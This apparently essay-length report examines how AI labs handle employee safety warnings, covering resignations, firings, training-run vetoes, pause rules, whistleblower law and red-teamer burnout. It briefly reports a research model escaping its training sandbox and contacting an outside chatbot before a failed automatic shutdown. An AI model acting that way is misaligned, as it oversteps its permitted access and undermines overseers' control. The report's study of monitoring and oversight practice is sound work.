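Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon criticised Anthropic for racing to reach superintelligence first because it believes it is the only responsible AI company.

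Coxon told Axios that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up all of them is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. His agreement would have made it hard for Anthropic to portray Coxon as a nervous young man, had it wanted to. According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and Coxon stood out because he reached so many people.

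It is less clear whether Coxon changed any decision. By late September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, but Amodei had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter before Coxon resigned, so he evidently didn't need Coxon to persuade him. Coxon also left the industry. Someone who resigns in protest can do so only once and then loses access to the evidence, while a tester who stays can report on each new model.

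### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

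Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and was told that the way he communicated with METR was the problem. He says he tried to follow company policies that were still changing. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She says she reported it within minutes.

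Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not given details of the conduct it objected to. The effect on other staff depends less on who is right than on whether they know what is allowed. If they have to guess which conversation with an outside evaluator might get them fired, they have a reason to avoid all of them. That would probably affect anxious employees most, though nobody has tested it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which would be useful even if the firings were justified.

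Their letter also contains evidence against the claim that organizations dismiss warnings. They write that, until the firings, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside experts. They had an interest in presenting their conduct as normal, but they also had good reason to be angry with the company, so their praise deserves to be taken seriously. Wang also says that she coined the term "pacing", which OpenAI used in the title of its August announcement, less than two months before it fired her.

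### When much of the staff is worried

By November, doubts about safety were apparently common at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

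OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company promised to stop training, and the argument over what to release was still going on at the end of November.

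The two dozen people who talked to a reporter are not a random sample, and the article doesn't estimate how many of their colleagues agree. According to Korbak and his co-authors, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which is firmer evidence that concern is widespread. But someone can support having a way to slow down without believing that the current models are unsafe.

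The head of alignment science, the chief scientist of a rival company and more than a thousand others have publicly expressed concern, so a worried employee hardly fits the picture of a lone Cassandra whom nobody believes. One more worried employee also adds little information. People at the same company read the same reports and talk to one another, so their opinions are far from independent.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how to respond to warnings. An executive may accept that a model could be dangerous and still continue training because he thinks a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Employees may think he is badly wrong, and they may be right, but hiring more people who notice danger wouldn't change his mind, because he already believes the warning.

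These accounts also don't measure anyone's anxiety. Coxon, Leike and the researchers who spoke to Axios may be unusually watchful, or they may be calm people who found an argument convincing. It would be a mistake to count their warnings as successes of threat vigilance, or their frustrations as examples of how companies treat anxious people.

### Who can veto a training run

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring four separate groups to each approve a risky release, and giving each group a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. The essay concedes that a company can easily ignore such a system if it isn't committed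 to it.

OpenAI moved some way towards this on 28 September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines under which a team would have to write structured safety documentation before starting or continuing an advanced reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare.

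*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Once the safety case is ready, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of these leaders can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI says it is putting these recommendations into practice and expects to revise them.

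The benefit of having three vetoes instead of one depends on how differently the three people judge. If each had the skill and threshold of the calm reviewer in the earlier example, and their errors were independent, at least one would veto about 94% of hazardous runs and 28% of harmless ones. If all three got the same impression from every safety case, the figures would be 60% and 11%, the same as for one reviewer. Three senior people at the same company, reading the same document and facing the same competitors, are probably closer to sharing one impression than to erring independently.

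The senior research leader may also be responsible for the run he is reviewing. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI tries to address this by holding such leaders accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. That could make a leader more careful, but it may make little difference if a delay is worse for him than a small chance of an accident.

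A junior employee does not get a veto, so her best chance to use the procedure is to write the dissent report, if the company lets her. She wouldn't have to interrupt anyone or decide whether her worry was strong enough to mention, because looking for problems would be her assignment. The training team would have to answer her in writing, however nervous she seemed. Nemeth's experiments suggest choosing someone who doubts the safety case, since assigned dissent tends to be less persuasive than sincere dissent. The company could ask for volunteers before each run and pick from those who think it should not go ahead.

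Even someone with a veto needs good information to use it well. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness work among existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the leaders of this research all reported to the head of safety. If so, one person with a veto would hear directly from the people assessing the worst risks, although the company could change those reporting lines.

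### Pausing without asking anyone

An automatic pause makes rank and personality matter much less, since nobody has to find the courage to ask for it. But automatic pauses can fail. On 20 September, a few days before OpenAI published its guidelines, one of its research models got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

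A rule that pauses a run when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped here, because somebody did acknowledge it. Acknowledging an alert can mean no more than pressing a button, as with the nurses who silenced their alarms.

OpenAI had described a better rule in August. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers instead wanted proof that flying was unsafe. If the September alert was for a likely violation of this kind, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier than they did.

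The rule gives software a power that a human tester doesn't seem to have. If the monitoring system flags a run, three teams have half an hour to explain it, but if Carla flags the same run because something in a transcript bothers her, her manager can wait until next week to read her message. A company could give her report some of the same force by requiring a senior colleague to answer it within a day and pausing the run if nobody does. It would also need to limit how many such reports each person can file, or check them quickly first. Otherwise, the vigilant reviewer's 406 flags would stop all the work.

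### Anonymous reports and whistleblower law

When a report is anonymous, a manager can't discount it because the writer seems nervous, but he also can't consider her track record and may have no way to ask her what she meant. In a team of six, he can probably guess who wrote it anyway. Someone outside the team could make track records usable by keeping the names and telling the manager only how often each writer's earlier reports had turned out to be right.

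Several laws now require such channels or protect the people who use them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the company's models as subject to both California's law and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | In force since January 2026 |
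| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill from May 2025 that Congress does not appear to have passed |

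SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, to update them monthly on the investigation, and to inform directors quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The law protects few people, however. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, because assessing risks may not have been part of his job. Crowdworkers and outside experts on a red team are often not employees. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover a post on social media or, apparently, a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. Other California laws protect more employees,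 but mainly when they report that someone has broken the law.

The EU directive covers more people, and their motives don't affect whether they are protected. It also protects people who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up internal reporting channels and normally respond within three months. People can also go directly to the authorities, but the directive protects them for going to the press only in certain cases, such as when earlier reports led to no suitable action or the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

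A threat-vigilant employee reacts to weak signs, which may not meet legal standards such as "reasonable" or "substantial". SB 53 sets an especially high bar by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A calm security expert who waits until she can reproduce a fault has much better legal protection than a colleague who reports it earlier on a hunch.

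These laws also work slowly. They may get an employee her job back or compensation, but none gives her the power to stop a training run. A company that wants early warnings has to protect weaker warnings than the law does.

### Unease as part of the job

Some organizations have tried to make worrying routine. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear power plants, which have fewer serious accidents than expected for such dangerous work. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe argue in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) that these organizations share a "preoccupation with failure". Their members treat a small lapse as a possible sign of a larger problem and encourage people to report mistakes.

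Weick and Sutcliffe describe a junior seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, his superiors formally commended him in front of the people his report had greatly inconvenienced. Unlike most red teamers, he was reporting his own mistake, so he didn't have to accuse anyone else.

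The concept of "chronic unease" is the closest thing in safety research to a recommendation of anxious people. In a 2014 review, Laura Fruhen, Rhona Flin and Ronald McLeod divided it into vigilance, a propensity to worry, pessimism, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", the ability to picture how things could go wrong. Vigilance sounds very much like a threat-vigilant disposition, and the propensity to worry sounds very much like trait anxiety. Flexible thinking and requisite imagination are closer to the security mindset.

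But the review was about managers, who can postpone a job when they feel uneasy without first having to convince someone else, as a junior would. For an AI company, this might suggest promoting a few worriers instead of only recruiting them. The evidence is thin, though, because the five components came from reading earlier research, not from an experiment showing that uneasy managers prevent more accidents.

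Researchers studying high-reliability organizations picked ones with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, but organizations with bad records may have been just as preoccupied with failure. Books about Cassandras have the same weakness. The research may also apply less well to AI, because carrier crews practise the same landings thousands of times. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. A tester who finds a strange line in a transcript may not know whether it matters, whereas a carrier crew knows that a loose tool can damage an engine.

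A procedure can make people look for problems even when they don't feel uneasy, and this does seem to carry over to AI organizations. A calm sailor searches the deck as carefully as an anxious one because that is the routine. If a company requires its testers to investigate every unexplained action by a model, it depends less on having hired someone who can't leave such things alone.

### The power to stop the line

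Toyota gives factory workers the power to stop production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the assembly line, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. If the leader can fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, production continues. Otherwise the line stops. John Shook, who helped Toyota bring its methods to a California plant it ran with General Motors, recalled in 2010 that General Motors managers were surprised at the idea of giving the plant's workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that the workers would be obliged to stop it.

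An obligation to stop work suits a junior worker better than a right to stop it. If stopping is her choice, she may worry about what the colleagues she holds up think of her, but if the rules require it, she is just doing her job. This might matter especially to people high in attachment anxiety, who fear rejection, although the students who hurried past the photocopier to report a computer virus were not easily put off.

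A formal right to stop work can also have little effect. On the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people, company policy gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work. That day, a pressure test gave puzzling results, and after some discussion the crew accepted an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Nobody used the authority in time. To use it, someone would have had to be fairly sure that more experienced colleagues were mistaken, and be willing to say so while an expensive rig stood idle.

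Giving everyone at an AI company the power to stop a training run outright would cause the opposite problem. Suppose 100 employees can each halt a run, and each has a 1% chance of doing so when nothing is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them halts a safe run. The most easily alarmed employee would in effect set the threshold for the whole company. If each halt lasted two weeks, managers would soon take the power back.

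Toyota's cord avoids this because pulling it first brings a team leader, who has a short time to deal with the problem. An AI company could copy that with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Any tester could call a check on a run, and a senior engineer would have half an hour to explain what the tester had seen or pause the run. Even if the run stopped during every check, 672 false alarms would take only as much time as one two-week pause. Some warnings would take far longer than half an hour to investigate, so the company would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be for a longer pause.

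The company could also track who calls these checks. If only senior staff call them, managers should ask the junior testers privately what they have noticed but not mentioned.

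## Burnout and how to prevent it

A tester who has burned out may see a strange line in a transcript and not have the energy to report it. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little that develop when stress at work goes on too long. The World Health Organization treats it as an occupational problem rather than an illness. Some people who work with harmful content also develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an illness with symptoms such as intrusive memories, nightmares and being constantly on guard.

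Red teamers and safety researchers face at least four sources of strain. Some content is disturbing, especially for testers who have to pose as an attacker and ask for it. Watching for rare events is tiring even when nothing upsetting turns up. Staff may also fear what AI will do, or feel that nobody listens to them. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others; blurring violent images, for example, won't help a researcher who loses sleep worrying about the next model.

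### Disturbing content and playing the attacker

To test a model, a red teamer may have to take on the persona of a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might use, and judge how harmful the model's answer is. Gillespie and colleagues quote one who proposed a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They compare the work with undercover policing, in which officers who regularly break rules for a good cause can lose their sense of who they are.

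*When Testing AI Tests Us*, published in 2025, calls red teaming "interactional labor". Content moderators judge material that other people made, whereas red teamers help to make it. The paper cites studies of US veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Red teamers know they aren't hurting anyone, but the paper also describes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The text version is fairly similar to typing to a chatbot, though stress during an experiment is very different from lasting harm.

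The paper then compares each part of a red teamer's work with another profession and looks for protective habits to borrow.

| Part of the work | Similar profession | What can go wrong | What red teams could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | The role's thoughts carry over into daily life | Steps for leaving the role, talks with colleagues, separate accounts for attacks |
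| Imagining who could be harmed | Therapists | Compassion fades after too many similar cases | A varied workload, a sense of shared purpose |
| Recording the harm | Conflict photographers | Dwelling on the images causes trauma | Personal exposure limits, rituals before and after, an in-house adviser |
| Doing it all again | Content moderators | Distress builds up | Smaller images without sound, paid peer supporters, news of results |

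Actors call the steps for leaving a role "de-roling". One method is to think of the character as a separate person. The paper suggests that red teamers could do the same with the malicious user they imitate, and could use a different username for attacks.

The case for these habits rests on analogy, and the paper doesn't report a trial of any of them on red teamers. Analogies can make a hazard plausible, but they are weaker evidence that a remedy will work. A war photographer has often been in physical danger, and an actor may play one character for months, while a red teamer can play four villains in a morning. It isn't obvious whether switching so often makes the roles easier to leave behind.

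Direct evidence about red teamers is scarce. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI, but only nine of them did red teaming. They also interviewed 22 people. Some described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and "moral injury", which is lasting guilt or shame about acts that violate one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there. People who were better at making a model misbehave could feel worse about having done it. On average, though, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The typical red teamer spent only 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40.

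The figures for content moderators are worse. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 moderators working for contractors in several countries, and a US sample of 45 people that included data labellers and technical support workers for comparison. About 26% of the moderators in each sample scored above the usual cut-off for probable PTSD, and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In clinical interviews, the US moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group. But moderators may see hundreds or thousands of items a day, many of them images or videos, so their rates are not a good guide for people who mostly read text for 15 hours a week.

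Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed testing AI. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study by Anthropic, surveyed workers who reviewed red-team conversations and found that they generally liked the task. One wrote that the tasks were "so fun". The survey went out after every 100 conversations, so it probably underrepresents people who hated the work and stopped early.

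A red-teaming session can both help and harm the people doing it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 people from less prestigious South Korean universities to get chatbots to express prejudices about such graduates. The participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but they also felt more capable and more in control. Each session lasted about two hours, so the study can't show how they would feel after a year of this work.

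### Watching for rare events

A reviewer who reads harmless logs all day may get worse at noticing harmful ones. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed more targets as their watch went on. His subjects watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half hour. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, and did slightly worse after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

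Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for targets is hard mental work. Many researchers had previously blamed boredom for the way performance declines the longer people watch. The watcher has to remember what a target looks like and make a fresh decision about every item, usually without finding one. People rate such tasks as very demanding and tend to finish them more distressed and less engaged than when they started.

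Hazards in AI logs may be far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 records were hazardous. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would encounter a hazard about once every three hours and twenty minutes, compared with one double jump every two and a half minutes. But logs are more interesting than a blank dial, and reviewers can usually take breaks, so Mackworth's percentages don't apply to log review.

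A low threshold for flagging records probably makes the job more tiring. In the example, the vigilant reviewer flags 406 records and the calm one flags 111. If each flag means a second look and a few lines of explanation, the vigilant reviewer does nearly four times as much of this work, most of it on records that turn out to be fine.

Long exposure to harmful content can also dull the sensitivity that made someone useful. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that becoming hardened to such content could cloud a worker's judgment. Others became more sensitive and could no longer watch violent television programmes. After two years, a watchful tester may have both problems, missing more at work while becoming more vigilant at home.

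### Fear of what AI will do

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that several people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had received professional counselling. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) reports that four people with knowledge of the matter mentioned the intense testing before each new model's release and how fast the technology was spreading and improving. The article also describes a growing burden on people who develop AI. Its headline includes the question "Are we making a monster?" and refers to developers taking sick leave and quitting.

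This is the most direct evidence of strain among AI safety staff, but it comes from four unnamed people. How worrying "several" absences are depends on the number of staff. The causes they gave also call for different remedies. More staff at the institute or more time from developers would ease overwork before a release, but would do little for someone who finds the results frightening.

Staff at AI companies have described similar fears. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, who wrote that he could "finally feel the existential threat" from AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). According to 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*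 (2026), Coxon told New York Magazine that the job had at first felt much like other mathematical research, but by the time he left, he thought he might be truly afraid of the next model.

Coxon's fear came from what he expected the next model to be able to do, not from reading violent transcripts, since he worked on making models more capable. A rota that limited exposure to disturbing content would not have changed those expectations.

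This sort of fear is awkward to treat because it may be justified. Gauthier and colleagues recommend training moderators in cognitive restructuring, a therapy technique for questioning distorted negative thoughts. One of their examples is "My future is bleak." A safety researcher might have reached that conclusion from test results, and a counsellor could talk her out of a correct warning. It seems wiser for the counsellor not to dispute the forecast and to treat its effects instead, such as sleepless nights or an inability to stop checking messages.

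### Being ignored

The standard definition of moral injury, which *When Testing AI Tests Us* quotes, covers "perpetrating, failing to prevent, or bearing witness to" acts that violate deeply held beliefs. A tester who warned about a flaw, saw the company release the model anyway and then read about the victims would have failed to prevent the harm, through no fault of her own.

Most research on moral injury concerns soldiers. A 2018 meta-analysis by Victoria Williamson and colleagues combined 13 studies and found that morally injurious events explained about 9% of the variation in PTSD symptoms and about 5% in depression. Both effects are modest, and a rejected bug report is usually much less serious than what soldiers experience in war.

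Whistleblowers are a closer comparison. In 2019, Peter van der Velden and colleagues reported on 27 people in the Netherlands who had exposed wrongdoing. About 85% had severe problems such as anxiety, depression or poor sleep, and about half had them at a clinical level, far more than in the general population. But the researchers had not measured these people's health before they spoke out. Retaliation and long legal disputes may have made them ill. Anxious people may also be more likely to report wrongdoing, as Ein-Dor's theory roughly predicts.

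Few AI staff expose their employer. More often, at least in the accounts that 不懂经 summarizes, former employees said that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, a 2025 study, also said that their organizations did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. Someone in that position may feel that her organization ignores both her concerns about the model and her own distress.

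Colleagues who stop responding to someone's frequent alarms get some relief, but the person raising them does not. If nobody investigates, she may keep worrying about a fault that never existed.

### Do anxious people burn out more?

Anxious people are probably more prone to burnout. A 2019 meta-analysis by Panagiota Koutsimani and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.46 between burnout and anxiety. In 2010, Brian Swider and Ryan Zimmerman combined studies of burnout and the five broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure. Together, the traits had a correlation of 0.57 with emotional exhaustion, and neuroticism was the most important of the five.

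Suppose a company recruited only from the most anxious tenth of applicants, and a fifth of people in general would burn out in the job. If the correlation between anxiety and burnout is really 0.46, about 48% of the recruits would burn out, compared with about 17% of everyone else. By the earlier estimate from Lozano's data, recruiting the top tenth for attachment anxiety would raise d′ by less than 0.2. The two figures concern different kinds of anxiety, but together they suggest that recruiting this way would do more harm than good.

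The true difference in risk is likely to be smaller. Most of the studies measured anxiety and burnout at the same time, so some people may have become anxious because they were burning out. Anxious people may also describe their lives more negatively in general, and questionnaires on anxiety and burnout cover similar feelings. A company needs to know how often people who were anxious when hired burn out later, which would require a study that followed new recruits.

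Gauthier and colleagues followed their US sample for three months. Frequent negative thoughts, stress and a habit of avoiding problems predicted more severe PTSD and depression at the end of that period. This is some of the most relevant evidence on who is most at risk, but the sample was small, and frequent negative thoughts can be an early symptom of depression as well as a cause.

Sigalit Ronen and Mario Mikulincer reported in 2009 that employees with higher attachment anxiety also reported more burnout. How close-knit employees thought their team was and how fairly they thought their organization treated people seemed to explain part of the link. That fits the earlier studies in which mixed teams did better when they were cohesive or well supported. It also means an employer can do something about the risk without changing anyone's personality.

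None of these studies measured a threat-vigilant disposition. The correlations are with unpleasant feelings, not with looking closely at logs, so a cheerful tester who checks everything may run no extra risk. A survey that found red teamers unusually watchful would also be hard to interpret, because the job may make people watchful instead of attracting people who already were. Zhang and colleagues list hypervigilance among the effects of content work.

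Burnout also reduces the benefit of hiring vigilant people. If the vigilant reviewer in the earlier example is on sick leave for a third of the year and nobody covers for her, she will find no more of the year's hazards than the calm reviewer. The company will also have had to deal with her false alarms.

### Shorter stretches and more control

Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off. A team could have two reviewers swap between reading logs and writing reports. Telling people after each signal whether they had detected it also helped. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and telling screeners whether they noticed them. An AI company could do the same with the planted faults it uses to test applicants, adding them to ordinary work when real hazards are too rare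 to keep reviewers alert.

The case for limiting disturbing content is less clear. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who spent more hours a week on harmful content slept worse (a correlation of about 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). These correlations don't show that the hours caused the bad sleep. Even if they did, rotating testers wouldn't reduce the total harm if harm rises in direct proportion to hours, because 30 hours of testing would do the same damage shared among three people as given to one. Rotation reduces the total only if the last hours of a long week do more damage than the first. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it in red teams.

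Limits alone won't be enough if Gauthier and colleagues are right that the amount of exposure is only part of the problem. Moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellbeing were more depressed. Research on other jobs supports this. In 2017, Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined trials of measures against burnout in doctors. Organizational changes, such as to schedules and workload, had a larger average effect than training for individual doctors (0.45 standard deviations against 0.18). Training people to be resilient is usually easier to arrange than changing their workload, which may explain why employers like it.

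Control over the work matters too. In a 2006 meta-analysis of studies that followed workers over time, Stephen Stansfeld and Bridget Candy found that people whose jobs combined high demands with little control had about 80% higher odds of developing a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety. A tester who has a deadline but can't refuse a task or delay a release has this kind of job. Letting testers call a check on a training run might therefore protect them as well as the public. Staff at outside institutes may feel more strain because they see the dangers but usually can't stop a release.

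Many organizations let testers opt out of topics they find upsetting, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be able to refuse. An opt-out works better if the manager offers everyone a choice of assignments at the start, so nobody has to explain why they can't face a particular one.

### Debriefing and counselling

Debriefing has a mixed record in medicine. In a trial published in 1997 by Jonathan Bisson and colleagues, some burn patients had a single session in which they talked through what had happened and how they had felt. Thirteen months later, 26% of them had PTSD, compared with 9% of patients who had no session. The debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. A later review of such trials found no evidence that single sessions prevent PTSD.

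The actors' practice that *When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends is rather different from what the trials tested. Colleagues talk regularly about how it felt to play a role, and they haven't just survived a traumatic event such as a fire. Even so, the trials are a reason to keep these meetings voluntary and to avoid making testers describe in detail the worst thing they saw that day.

The evidence for informal conversation is somewhat better. The paper describes research by Ruth Spence and colleagues in which content moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed. Using counselling services had no significant link with distress, but people who feel worse are more likely to go, so this doesn't show that counselling fails.

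Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues could get professional support. About 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers, and users rated its usefulness at 3.9 out of 5. Keeping a journal also scored 3.9, and disconnecting from work scored 4.1. One interviewee found the sessions a waste of time because the rules did not allow discussion of problems outside work. Another liked group therapy, where colleagues described similar experiences.

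Staff may be struggling even when few of them use counselling. Gillespie and colleagues criticize organizers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Moderators have avoided counsellors because they feared the counsellors would report back to their employer, or because they didn't want to inflict the content on someone else. Red teamers who have signed non-disclosure agreements may also be unsure what they can say. An anxious employee has another reason to stay away if she thinks her manager already attributes her warnings to nerves. An outside counsellor, with a written promise of confidentiality and clear permission to discuss the work, would remove some of these obstacles.

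A more specific remedy for intrusive images is to play a visual game such as Tetris soon after seeing them. In a 2018 trial by Lalitha Iyadurai and colleagues, 71 people who had come to an emergency department after a traffic accident either briefly recalled the accident and played Tetris, or did a simple writing task. The Tetris players had 62% fewer intrusive memories of the accident over the next week. The idea is that the game competes with the images while the brain is still storing them. It might help someone who has just seen a horrible picture, and at least one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees already played Tetris for this reason. It is much less likely to help with guilt or fear about the future.

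### Automated testing

Companies could protect testers by having software write the attacks. A red teamer in the AURA study liked using a prepared list of prompts because it let them think "okay, I didn't come up with this". This seems helpful for anyone who feels guilty about the harmful things they can imagine.

When software carries out the attacks, people still have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports a study in which software attacked several models, and the researchers had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm to analyse the output. They warn that people who review automated tests face much the same exposure as people who write attacks by hand. To automate the reading too, a company usually needs people to label examples first. A red teamer quoted in *Organization Matters* felt guilty that labelling harmful content exposed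 colleagues to "mental harm".

Automation may make the remaining work worse. Software takes over the routine cases first, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that people could be left with the strangest and most disturbing ones. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a company that thinks it has automated the job may also spend less on the people who still do it. And a tester who used to invent attacks may now spend the day watching software do so, which replaces the risk of moral injury with the problems of prolonged monitoring that Mackworth studied.

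### Telling people what became of their warning

The easiest measure is to tell people what their work led to. The sociologist Sarah Roberts found that content moderators felt best about their work when they knew it had made a difference, for example by helping to save a child, but they had no regular way of finding out. *When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes telling red teamers about safety features that came from their findings.

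There is only indirect evidence that meeting people who benefit from their work protects staff from burnout. In a field experiment published in 2007, Adam Grant and colleagues had university fundraisers talk for a few minutes with a student whose scholarship their work had helped fund. A month later, the fundraisers were spending more than twice as long on the phone with donors as before. The meeting increased their effort, but people can work harder while wearing themselves out.

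Answering a vigilant tester's warnings has other benefits, however. If Carla learns that an odd log line was harmless, and why, she can stop worrying about it and will be less likely to flag the next one like it. Hearing that her manager understood the risk and accepted it may upset her, but she will know that repeating the warning more loudly won't help. Most warnings about rare hazards are false, so a company that replied only to the ones that proved real would leave most of its testers' worries unanswered.

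### Contractors

Contractors do much of this work and often have the least protection. In the United States, many people get health insurance through their employer, so contractors may go without. *When Testing AI Tests Us* mentions a content moderator who had to ask full-time employees at the company for money to see a psychiatrist. Red teamers on short projects can be in the same position. They also have good reason to hide distress from whoever decides whether to give them another contract.

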